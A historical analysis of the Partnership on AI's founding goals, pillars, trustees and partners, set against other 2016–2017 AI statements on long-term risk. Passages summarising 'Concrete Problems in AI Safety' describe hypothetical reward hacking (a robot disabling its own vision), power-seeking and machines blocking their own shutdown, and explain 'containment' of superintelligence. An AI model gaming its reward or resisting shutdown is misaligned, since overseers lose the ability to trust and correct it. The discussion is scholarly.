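Besides tenets and pillars, the Partnership published goals, and these did change. The launch press release, as reproduced by TelecomTV, listed "the trustworthiness, reliability and robustness of the technology" among the companies' areas of work. A copy of the launch website on the blog Learning Ecosystems, labelled September 2016, includes the same three qualities, as does iClarified's *Apple Joins Partnership on AI as Founding Member* (2017), which listed the Partnership's goals on 27 January, the day Apple joined.

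The next available copy of the website dates from April 2017, when another blog reproduced it. In that copy, *Partnership on AI*, by Horvitz and Suleyman, introduced a longer list of goals that added "containment" and "safety."

| | September 2016 to 27 January 2017 | April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goals | Three: best practices, public understanding, an open platform for discussion | Four: the same three, plus socially beneficial uses of AI |
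| Qualities of the technology | Trustworthiness, reliability, robustness | Trustworthiness, reliability, containment, safety, robustness |
| Ethics and fairness | Ethics, fairness and inclusivity | Fairness and inclusivity; values and ethics |
| Openness | Transparency and interoperability | Explanation and transparency; interoperability |
| Privacy | Privacy | Security and privacy |

"Containment" is the more striking addition. In discussions of superintelligence, it means confining a system, for instance by cutting it off from the internet, so that it can't do much damage even if its goals are bad. Security engineers also talk about containing a faulty program or a break-in, so the word doesn't have to refer to superintelligence. But it would be an odd choice for someone thinking only of medical diagnosis or lane-keeping, and a company that wanted to keep frightening ideas about AI off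 its website would probably not have added it.

If the copies are accurate, the wording on the website changed between 27 January and April. The six independent trustees, one of them from OpenAI, took their seats at the start of that period, and the board first met on 3 February. The timing does not establish who made the change, because someone may have drafted the new words months earlier. DeepMind, a founder, had its own researchers working on long-term safety, and the founders had promised "secure constraints" in September, which is close to containment.

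Another reason for doubt is that the revision was extensive, also adding explanation, security, values and a separate goal about beneficial uses of AI. "Containment" and "safety" might reflect a trustee's argument or a writer's wish for a more complete list. Drafts, minutes or the recollection of someone who was there could settle the question.

Lyons repeated the new word, "containment", when she described the goals to Congress in 2018, but it appears in none of the pillars that the Partnership announced in May 2017. The Partnership assigned its working groups to pillars, so containment was one of its stated aims but did not belong to any particular group.

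### What the omissions can show

None of these texts mentions superintelligence, extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so the Partnership had not explicitly committed itself to work on them. A partner could cite the pillars to demand work on biased algorithms, but a partner who wanted work on superintelligence had to argue from phrases that other members could reasonably read differently. As with Rossi's launch statement, the omission is not evidence of what the founders believed, or that anyone proposed a sentence about existential risk and was overruled.

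An omission is more significant where someone with the concern would have raised it. The co-chairs' letter on the website is a more obvious place to discuss extinction than a description of medical AI, because in it Horvitz and Suleyman explained why the Partnership existed. They wrote that AI had reached an "inflection point", thanks to more data, more computing power and better algorithms. Their concerns were the safety and trustworthiness of AI, the fairness and transparency of systems, AI's intended and unintended influences on people, and jobs. They also acknowledged that it was uncertain how widely the wealth AI created would be shared.

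The letter expresses the hope of pursuing "the long-term dream of mastering the computational science of intelligence", but does not discuss what might happen if the dream came true. In its May 2017 announcement, the Partnership on AI also used "long-term" to express a hope, that AI would help solve long-term social problems.

The most telling omission of human extinction is in a later version of the Partnership's FAQ, from after Lyons's time as director. In answer to a question about the biggest risks associated with AI, the Partnership repeated the concerns from the co-chairs' letter almost word for word, listing safety first, and referred readers to the pillars. Someone who counted extinction among the biggest risks would have had every reason to mention it there. The answer is good evidence of the organisation's official priorities at that time, but much weaker evidence of what Horvitz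 or Suleyman had thought privately in 2016.

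## How other AI statements of 2016 and 2017 treated long-term risk

The Partnership's silence about extinction would look more suspicious if most other groups writing about AI at the time had discussed it. University researchers, a professional society for engineers, the US government and the Future of Life Institute all published statements between June 2016 and January 2017. If commercial motives alone explained the companies' silence, we would expect groups without products to sell to have said more about superintelligence. The comparison is rough because some of the same people worked on several of these documents.

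### Stanford and AI Now

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had started, released its first report on 1 September 2016, the day the *New York Times* revealed the companies' talks. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) considered how AI might change a typical North American city over fifteen years. It covered eight parts of city life, including transport, healthcare and employment. Most of its seventeen authors were academics, but Ece Kamar worked at Microsoft's research laboratory and Astro Teller ran X, a research division of Google's parent company.

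The panel said little about superintelligence beyond stating that it had found no reason to regard AI as an imminent threat to humankind. Some computer specialists believed in a "singularity", after which machines would be more intelligent than people and might threaten them. Peter Stone, the computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who chaired the panel, said in the *Times* story that it was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this in the report."

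Two years later, Grosz and Stone (2018) described in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* how the panel had reached its scope. The study's oversight committee, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, asked for a report on city life over fifteen years, which also ruled out military uses. The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Grosz and Stone still thought that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". So the panel left out superintelligence partly because of its instructions and partly because its members thought the idea far-fetched. The Partnership's founders would have behaved the same way if they were sincere.

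However, the panel had its own reasons to want the public calm. It warned that misunderstandings could fuel opposition to useful technology and that poorly informed regulation would be "a tragic mistake" if it stifled innovation. Fast and Horvitz expressed much the same worry that month. The *Times* also reported that Horvitz funded the study, and Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor on the committee that oversaw it, became one of the Partnership's independent trustees four months later. The Stanford report is therefore a less independent check on the Partnership than its university affiliation suggests.

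The AI Now symposium of July 2016 is a better check, although it too had links to the companies. The AI Now Institute says that the White House's science office, the National Economic Council and New York University's Information Law Institute helped organise it. About a hundred experts spent a day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. The symposium's full title ended with "in the Near Term", and its leaders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, also kept to the near term in the report they published in September.

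Crawford worked at Microsoft and Whittaker at Google, but they did not simply speak for their employers. In a *New York Times* opinion piece that June, Crawford had argued that worry about superintelligence and extinction distracted from the discrimination that AI systems were already causing, and let companies off lightly. A year later, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) again covered only the "present and near future", with chapters on labour, bias, rights and governance. People who wanted to hold companies to account could thus choose nearly the same subjects as the Partnership.

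### The White House report

In October 2016, two weeks after the Partnership's launch, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which openly discussed human extinction but argued that the risk should hardly affect policy. A subcommittee of officials prepared the report after public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. Terah Lyons, later the Partnership's executive director, was the subcommittee's executive secretary.

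The officials used the term "General AI" for a future system at least as capable as a person across all mental tasks. They described the fear that such systems would design better ones until people were "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They agreed with what they saw as the industry consensus that General AI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. They were more confident that it was far off than the AI researchers in a survey they cited, half of whom thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The officials considered such predictions highly uncertain.

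*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report published in October 2016, concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

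That is a good argument for measures that help in either case, such as better testing, but a weaker one for decisions about how fast AI should advance. The officials recommended more money for basic AI research. They also quoted *Is This Time Different?* (Furman, 2016), a speech at the AI Now symposium in which Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Someone who expected superintelligence soon might want safety research to get well ahead first. The speech was about AI's effects on the economy, and that December Furman signed the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). A month later he too was an independent trustee of the Partnership.

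Superintelligence takes up less than a page of the roughly forty-page report, but the officials also made a practical recommendation about it. They had asked researchers how a government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine housework as well as a person can. Others suggested watching for a single method that replaced several specialised ones, or for a system that solved a particular hard problem, such as applying what it learned in one task to very different ones.

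The officials wanted industry to keep the government informed about its progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". The Partnership would have been an obvious place to organise such warnings, but neither the tenets nor the pillars of the following May included a commitment to do so.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to control very advanced AI. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduced the White House report's passage on superintelligence eight days after the report's release. The Partnership gave long-term researchers no such passage, and MIRI's interest suggests that even the White House's dismissive passage gave them something to respond to.

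### Google's researchers and the cleaning robot

The Partnership's launch came three months after researchers from Google and elsewhere had published a paper connecting ordinary accidents to the dangers of more capable systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google, and the others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They imagined a robot that cleans an office and described five ways in which it could go wrong:

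- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it finds no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Lack of scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones.
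- Unsafe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping, and one of them is to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean on a factory floor, and its harsh cleaning materials do harm in an office.

Side effects and reward hacking happen when the designer gives the robot the wrong goal. Oversight is a problem when the designer can judge the robot's behaviour but doing so often is impractical. Exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the goal is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

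Side effects show how a small household problem can lead to a larger one. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking vases, but could not list everything else it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising any change from the room's initial state, but the robot would then try to prevent changes made by people or nature. A better rule would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, although standing still is not always harmless, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

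"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses discouraging a robot from gaining influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. One existing measure of influence, called empowerment, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and one with a key has more. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, the information in the choice of whether to press it, so a penalty on empowerment would hardly discourage a robot from getting access to the button. The penalty might even encourage the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

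"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalizing a machine for gaining influence, so that a cleaning robot, for example, would not bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. A penalty that worked would also address Bostrom's worry about power-seeking machines. The paper's section on side effects also mentions research on stopping a machine from blocking its own shutdown.

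Amodei and colleagues expected the five problems to become more important as systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complex surroundings and acted with less human supervision. They cited Bostrom, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them could make the discussion too speculative. They thought practical research on present systems would probably help with "both short- and long-term" risks. That was uncertain, since a penalty that works on a cleaning robot might fail on a system clever enough to find a way round it.

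The problems apply to the present. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of them to real cases and uses those cases to look for aspects of the problem that the original categories neglect. The White House officials also treated the problems as present ones. They quoted the whole list under "Safety and Control", far from their page on superintelligence, and summed it up as the question of how to give machines common sense.

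Google let its staff publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and they thanked the company for its encouragement, which weakens the idea that Google wanted them to keep quiet about long-term risk. The paper also shows that people who cared about the long term might prefer to write about practical accidents. The Partnership's safety pillar could have used practical language for a similar reason. But the pillar classifies systems by where people use them, and an office cleaning robot is not obviously safety-critical. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by what went wrong in the design, so their categories apply to both a vacuum cleaner and a superintelligence. They also explained why they were setting superintelligence aside, which the Partnership did not do.

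### Engineers and the Asilomar conference

Two documents from the winter of 2016 to 2017 gave long-term risk its own section. In December 2016 the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, written with the help of more than a hundred people. One of its eight main sections covers the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. That section's committee warned that unexpected behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety to a system after building it may be difficult. It also thought future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did.

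The IEEE's method made it easier to include a section on superintelligence. Each committee wrote about its own subject, and the society published the result as a draft for public comment, not as its official position. People who doubted that superintelligence was possible could work on personal data or employment law without having to approve that section. IBM's Francesca Rossi was on the initiative's executive committee, so at least one founder of the Partnership had direct knowledge of an organisation that covered near-term and long-term problems together.

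The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, where participants produced a list of 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was pleased that its researchers and advisers had helped to develop the principles, so people who worked on extinction risk clearly had some influence on the text.

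The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are about "longer-term issues":

- People should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities, since there is no consensus about them.
- Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and deserves matching care and resources.
- Planning for catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to "their expected impact".
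- Systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number need strict controls.
- People should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity.

Several of these principles are worded so that a sceptic could accept them. The expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely can endorse the third of these and still recommend modest precautions. This matters for the explanation that the companies left out whatever they could not all accept. A large group that disagreed about superintelligence found sentences about it that nearly everyone could support, and the Partnership could have borrowed one of them.

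But companies may have been harder to persuade than conference participants. The institute chose whom to invite, and the participants spoke only for themselves. The Partnership's text committed whole companies, whose lawyers, as Horvitz noticed, worried about the wording. A researcher risks little by mentioning existential risk, but if the Partnership had mentioned it, a newspaper could have reported that Amazon or IBM had admitted its products might end humanity.

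It isn't clear how many of the Partnership's trustees signed the principles. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed, including Anthony Romero, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). But Carol Rose, who led the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, represented it on the Partnership's board, and Romero's signature doesn't show what she thought. Even a trustee's signature would be fairly weak evidence of concern about long-term risk, because someone could sign a list of 23 principles mainly for the ones on privacy or shared prosperity.

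### Did the pillars follow the Asilomar principles?

Xconomy's remark that several pillars "hew closely" to the Asilomar principles is fair for some of them. The labour pillar and the principle on shared prosperity both aim to spread AI's economic gains widely. The pillar on social influences resembles the principles on privacy and on using AI to respect rather than subvert civic life. The safety pillar's goal of systems aligned with people's ethics and preferences is similar to the principle on value alignment, although the principle is about "highly autonomous" systems and the pillar is about tools in places such as hospitals.

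The fairness pillar matches the principles poorly. Its main subject is bias in data, which none of the 23 principles mentions. Under the principles, there should be explanations when AI causes harm or helps to decide court cases, but this falls short of the pillar's commitment to detect and correct biases. No pillar corresponds to the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, or to any of the five on longer-term issues. The companies had also dropped warfare from their public agenda before the launch.

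Some borrowing also went the other way, from the Partnership's tenets to the Asilomar principles published four months later. The Asilomar principle on shared benefits says that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is almost exactly the Partnership's first tenet. The principle on research culture calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers, while the eighth tenet calls for cooperation, trust and openness. The Asilomar principles apparently kept some of the tenets' phrases and added a section on the long term. Both texts are short, so lack of space can't explain why the tenets had no such section.

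### The same people, different documents

The near-term emphasis was common outside the companies. The Stanford panel thought superintelligence too far-fetched to discuss, AI Now thought other harms more urgent, and the White House thought the same policies would work whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. The Partnership's founders could have sincerely held any of these opinions, so its agenda alone is poor evidence that they were trying to divert attention.

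Its founders and trustees must have known about the alternative, however. Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, had moved to OpenAI and held its seat on the Partnership's board from January 2017. Greg Corrado, who represented Google on the board, had given detailed comments on a draft of the paper. Rossi helped to run the IEEE's initiative, and Lyons had worked on a government report that discussed extinction. The circle remained small, and by 2021 Lyons and Grosz were both on the steering committee of the AI Index, an annual survey that grew out of the Stanford study (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021).

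These people could write about long-term risk, or work alongside those who did, when the document allowed it. This makes the Partnership's form a likelier cause of its silence than ignorance or a general taboo in industry. The Partnership needed rival companies to agree on one short public text, while *Concrete Problems* and *Ethically Aligned Design* did not. This does not explain why no founder insisted on a cautious sentence like those the Asilomar participants accepted.

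| Document | Who wrote it | Treatment of long-term risk | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, half of them at Google | Studies present accidents partly to prepare for more capable systems | Brief mentions of superintelligence; all five problems are relevant |
| Stanford report, September 2016 | Stone and colleagues, mostly academics | Finds no imminent threat and sets the singularity aside | Almost none |
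| AI Now report, September 2016 | Crawford and Whittaker, after a symposium of about 100 experts | Limits itself to the near term | Outside its scope |
| Tenets, September 2016 | The Partnership's founding companies | "Secure constraints", with no mention of superintelligence | One phrase |
| White House report, October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Discusses extinction, but says it should have little effect on policy | Less than a page, plus advice on milestones |
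| *Ethically Aligned Design*, December 2016 | Committees convened by the IEEE | Warns that very capable systems may be dangerous and hard to make safe later | One of eight main sections |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Participants in a Future of Life Institute conference | Calls for planning against existential risks | Five of 23 principles |
| Thematic pillars, May 2017 | The Partnership | "Aligned" systems in safety-critical fields, with no mention of superintelligence | A few phrases |

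## Who was admitted in 2017 and what influence they had

The founding companies wrote the tenets on their own, but from 27 January 2017 six of the twelve trustees on the Partnership's board were independent. According to the announcement in MacDailyNews, all twelve had equal voting rights. If the companies had been steering the agenda away from existential risk, or leaving out whatever one of them disliked, the independent trustees could now object.

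### The six independent trustees

Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) gives the posts that most of the six held:

- Dario Amodei, a research scientist at OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and president of AAAI
- Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped to run its centre for law and technology
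- Carol Rose, executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts
- Eric Sears, a senior programme officer at the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity
- Jason Furman, an economist who had just left the White House for the Peterson Institute for International Economics

These people received their seats before their organisations had formally joined. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017), a republished Quartz report, described the organisations as "not officially affiliated yet". AAAI, the ACLU and OpenAI had become partners by May. The partners the Partnership announced that year did not include the MacArthur Foundation, the Peterson Institute or Berkeley as a university, so Sears, Furman and Mulligan had votes without representing a partner organisation.

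Company representatives, who then made up the board, chose the people who were to balance the companies. Horvitz told Quartz that the board had selected candidates for their expertise in civil rights, economics and open research. The list leaves out safety, but it is the reporter's summary, and Horvitz may have mentioned safety too. OpenAI seems to have qualified through open research, since it was then a nonprofit that promised to share its findings.

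OpenAI was also not fully independent of the founding companies. Campus Technology names Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among OpenAI's supporters.

Amodei was the only one of the six whose own research concerned long-term safety. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's biography *Dario Amodei*, led several OpenAI teams working on long-term safety, including how to "embed human preferences and values in future powerful AI systems". The biography covers his whole time at OpenAI, so he may have started leading some of these teams after 2017. Mulligan advised a Berkeley centre that worked on cybersecurity, though it had "long-term" in its name.

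Amodei was one of twelve trustees and could not have changed the agenda alone. If the board decided by simple majority, he would have needed six other votes, at least one of them from a company trustee. His most likely company allies were Francesca Rossi of IBM, who advised the Future of Life Institute, and Greg Corrado of Google, who had commented on a draft of *Concrete Problems*. The company trustees would likewise have needed at least one independent vote to pass anything. Since each half could block the other, the board would have tended to choose subjects that no one strongly opposed.

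### What the trustees wanted

Rose was the most outspoken. She told Quartz that people who build AI make choices that are "not neutral", and asked whether they would let it perpetuate existing biases or serve "the 1% but not the 99%". In her statement as a trustee, Partnership on AI's *Carol Rose*, she welcomed the chance to join leaders who would shape "the future of human society". She promised to defend equality, justice and freedom, although the phrase "the future of human society" could also be about superintelligence. She said she would leave if the Partnership turned out to be toothless.

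Furman wanted more AI because he thought American productivity was growing too slowly. He told Quartz that people would accept more of it only if they got "the positives and not the negatives", which he thought would take public policy as well as best practices. He repeated the point about policy in Partnership on AI's *Jason Furman*, which seems slightly at odds with the organisation's promise not to lobby. Sears mentioned civil rights, civil liberties and security. Kambhampati, writing for AAAI in a statement of support on the Partnership on AI's website, hoped to improve the public's understanding of how AI would "augment and benefit our lives".

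None of these four asked for work on superintelligence, and Kambhampati had already said publicly that he hoped the group would leave doomsday scenarios aside. Quartz did not quote Amodei, so his aims in January 2017 have to be guessed from his research. *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice*, an AFP report, mentioned his appointment just after recalling warnings by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's funders, that AI could ruin humanity or end up in the hands of a few people. Musk's concern about control by a few could explain why OpenAI would want a seat among the largest companies in the field, but AFP did not report anyone at OpenAI giving that reason.

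The trustees who explained their views were therefore content with near-term ethics, and Rose and Sears wanted the companies held to it. This is evidence against the idea that the companies imposed the agenda on reluctant outsiders. It is weaker evidence about the companies' motives, because they had chosen these outsiders, and founders who wanted to avoid talk of extinction could have looked for people with these views.

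### The partners of May and October

The Partnership on AI announced 22 new partners on 16 May 2017. In October it named 21 more and introduced its first executive director, Terah Lyons, who came from a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. It said it already had 32 partners, which is correct only if Google and DeepMind are counted separately. The 21 additions brought the total to 53.

The table sorts all 53 by their main activity. Some placements are debatable, especially that of OpenAI, which aimed to build very capable AI as well as make it safe.

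| Main activity | Partners before May 2017 | Joined in May | Joined in October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Cogitai, eBay, Intel, McKinsey & Company, Salesforce, SAP, Sony, Zalando | Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI, NVIDIA | 19 |
| Rights, privacy, technology policy and ethics | ACLU | Center for Democracy & Technology, Centre for Internet and Society (India), Data & Society, Digital Asia Hub, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Future of Privacy Forum, Human Rights Watch, Upturn | AI Now Institute, Amnesty International, Article 19, Doteveryone, Hastings Center, Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Oxford Internet Institute, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, University of Washington Tech Policy Lab | 18 |
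| Computing and engineering research | AAAI | Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Association for Computing Machinery, Fraunhofer IAO, a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology department, Tufts University's robotics laboratory, UCL Engineering | 7 |
| Long-term risk | None | Future of Humanity Institute | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute | 3 |
| Long-term risk alongside other aims | OpenAI | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | None | 2 |
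| Other nonprofits | None | AI Forum of New Zealand, UNICEF, XPRIZE Foundation | Omidyar Network | 4 |
| All partners | 10 | 22 | 21 | 53 |

Only three partners, about 6% of the total, worked mainly on long-term risk: Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the institute behind the 2015 open letter, and the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell. Including OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre raises the share to about 9%. Groups concerned with rights, privacy, policy and ethics outnumbered the three by six to one and made up more than half of the 34 nonprofits. People worried about superintelligence would have been a small minority on any topic where the number of partners mattered.

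The low count does not show that the Partnership kept such groups out, because only a handful of organisations worked mainly on extinction risk from AI in 2017, while there were a great many civil-liberties groups and university policy centres. MIRI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are missing from the 2017 lists, but it isn't known whether either applied. The three extinction-risk groups that did join were among the most prominent in the field. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, had done much to publicise existential risk, which suggests that the founders did not want to exclude the subject altogether.

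The admissions are more consistent with a milder kind of diversion, in which the companies admitted groups worried about long-term safety but did not organise the work around that concern. There is some hint of this in the May announcement. The Partnership on AI introduced some of the new partners' representatives and linked two of them to pillars, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony to collaboration between people and AI and Chris Fabian of UNICEF to AI and social good. It also mentioned Stephen Cave, who led the Leverhulme Centre, for investigating "the profound impact that many expect AI will have". It listed the Future of Humanity Institute among the new members without introducing anyone from it, and linked nobody to the safety pillar. This is weak evidence, though, since most of the 22 new members got no introduction either.

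### What the new partners said they wanted

The Future of Humanity Institute was the clearest about safety, because it had chosen to work on the safety-critical pillar. It already collaborated with DeepMind, so membership offered it more partners for its existing research.

The Leverhulme Centre was vaguer, hoping for "new allies and opportunities" in what it expected to be one of the century's great challenges, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence joins international coalition*. The centre had opened the previous October with a £10 million grant and a mission to make "the AI revolution go as well as possible for humanity". The table lists it as mixed because that mission could cover both superintelligence and biased algorithms.

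Other nonprofits wanted to extend their existing work to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American policy group, had accepted an invitation to join. In the group's *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies*, its counsel Brenda Leong stressed data ethics and fair information practices, the long-standing rules about what organisations may do with personal records. Doteveryone, a British group that campaigned for responsible technology, wrote in *We’re joining the Partnership on AI* that it planned to contribute to discussions about making AI "more fair, transparent and accountable", a phrase close to the title of one of the Partnership's pillars.

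Groups on both sides of the debate could therefore find a heading that fit their existing work. The agenda covered privacy and fairness explicitly, while Bostrom's institute had to rely on one sentence about alignment with people's ethics and preferences.

The agenda also left out autonomous weapons, a near-term subject. None of its pillars covered warfare, although one of the new partners, Human Rights Watch, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international effort to ban weapons that choose their own targets. A dislike of speculation can't explain the omission, because autonomous weapons are not speculative in the way superintelligence is. The omission fits the view that the companies left out whatever divided them. But Human Rights Watch joined on the day the Partnership announced the pillars, and may never have had a chance to propose one.

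In May, Xconomy asked how much influence the civil-society groups would have when their positions conflicted with the business interests of member companies.

### Who wrote the pillars

By the time the Partnership published the pillars, half its board was independent, so the companies could not have issued them if all the independent directors had objected. This does not establish whether anyone outside the companies helped write them.

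The founding companies probably had some version of the agenda before Amodei, Rose and the others joined the board. In the January announcement, the founders wrote that since September they had been working with colleagues and partners "to formulate directions for forthcoming research programs and activities". They expected to publish the initial programme shortly after the board's first meeting on 3 February. The programme then took more than three months to appear, perhaps because the new trustees had changes to make, or because twelve busy people were trying to run an organisation without a director.

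There is no direct evidence of who drafted the pillars. The Partnership named no author in its May announcement. When Lyons testified to Congress in April 2018, she said only that the pillars "were developed" from the goals and tenets. She had joined after the pillars were drafted and may not have known the details.

The Partnership's finances help a little in identifying who wrote its documents in the spring. According to the tax records in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, it took in about $7.5 million in 2017 and spent about $0.8 million. The only pay recorded is $33,989 for Lyons, who started in the autumn. With no staff in the spring, the Partnership must have relied on its trustees, people lent by the founding companies or paid consultants. The return lists Verity Harding of DeepMind as the board's treasurer and Frank Torres of Microsoft as its secretary.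 If they already held these posts in the spring, company staff were handling the board's paperwork and probably had some say over its content.

Between the launch press release and the pillars, the Partnership's public agenda gained jobs, criminal justice and projects for social good. These subjects match the backgrounds of Furman, who had written about automation and jobs, Rose, whose organisation worked on criminal justice, and Sears, who came from a charity. The match is weak evidence of their influence, because each subject had an earlier source. The companies had discussed jobs in private before the launch, according to the *New York Times*, and human rights were already in the sixth tenet. Horvitz's account of the selection also suggests that the founders recruited an economist because they already meant to work on the economy.

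It is also unclear whose influence made safety one of the Partnership's pillars. Amodei's arrival could explain it, but so could DeepMind's own safety researchers, who could also explain the word "containment" in the goals. The pillar's wording suggests that Amodei had little to do with it, because it starts from hospitals and roads. If he had written it, it would probably show at least a trace of the scheme in *Concrete Problems*, which starts from faults in design.

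Long-term safety organisations had few other chances to influence the headings. The Future of Humanity Institute joined on the day the headings were published, and the Future of Life Institute and Russell's centre joined five months later. Outside the founding companies, OpenAI was the only organisation seriously engaged in long-term safety that joined early enough to influence the headings.

### The Chicago retreat and its four initiatives

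The independent trustees' part is better documented for what the board decided in Chicago. There, the May announcement reports, the trustees agreed on four initiatives:

- working groups on particular topics and industries, to study and write best practices
- a Civil Society Fellowship to help people at nonprofits who wanted to collaborate on AI and society
- an "AI, People, and Society" award for the best paper across several conferences
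- a series of AI Grand Challenges, to encourage ambitious uses of AI on long-term social problems

Three of the initiatives were broad enough to include long-term safety. For example, a researcher could in principle have won the prize for a paper on machines that resist shutdown. The challenges were about using AI to solve society's problems, so they left less room for work on problems that AI itself might cause.

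The board's guests at the retreat were the investigative journalist Julia Angwin; the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan; and James Manyika, who directed McKinsey's research institute, which had recently published a large study of automation and jobs. Angwin had led an investigation into racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and Mullainathan had studied discrimination in hiring. They were good choices for a board that wanted to learn about bias and work. The Partnership named no guest known for research on long-term risk, although Amodei was on the board by then and could have briefed it on the subject.

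The fellowship addressed a practical limit on influence. A small charity has more trouble sparing one person for an unpaid working group than a company with thousands of engineers has sending several. Lyons testified to Congress that nonprofits faced "unique challenges" in doing such work, much of it voluntary, and that the Partnership was developing a programme to support them. Each working group had one chair from a company and one from a nonprofit, a more equal formal arrangement than in many industry bodies. By April 2018, partners had assigned more than 120 representatives to the first groups.

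In October 2017 the Partnership assigned Lyons to set priorities within each pillar. The newcomers, including the Future of Life Institute, could take part in this work from the Berlin meeting the following week. They could argue about which safety problems came first, but others had already chosen the heading those problems fell under.

### The end of OpenAI's seat

By 2021, OpenAI no longer had a seat on the board. Partnership on AI's archived *Meet the Team* page lists no trustee from OpenAI. The page must date from 2021, because it describes Rebecca Finlay as acting executive director and Lyons had left that January.

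Amodei's departure is hard to date. Lyons told Congress on 18 April 2018 that the board had a representative from OpenAI. The 2017 tax return lists Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan as directors, and the 2018 return lists none of them. Taken literally, the returns would mean that all three had left before 2018 began. That contradicts what Lyons said about OpenAI, unless someone else from the laboratory had briefly taken the seat.

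The 2017 return lists Amodei alongside Jerremy Holland of Apple and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook, who joined only in November 2018, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018). American nonprofits can get an extension to file a year's return until the middle of the following November. The preparer probably listed the board as it stood when filling in the form, and in that case Amodei was still a trustee in November 2018. The 2018 return omits him and two trustees who arrived in May 2019, so it seems to describe the board before they joined.

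Amodei most likely left between November 2018 and May 2019, after about two years. The returns aren't entirely reliable, since Rose is listed in 2018 and 2020 but not in 2019. Neither of the Partnership's board announcements from those months mentions Amodei. Three of the original six independent trustees disappear together, which looks more like the end of a fixed term than a disagreement over safety.

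Their successors did not bring long-term safety back. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2019) introduced Angela Glover Blackwell, founder of PolicyLink, which works for racial and economic equity, and Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who spoke about developing AI in "a socially ethical way". The announcement does not name the members they replaced.

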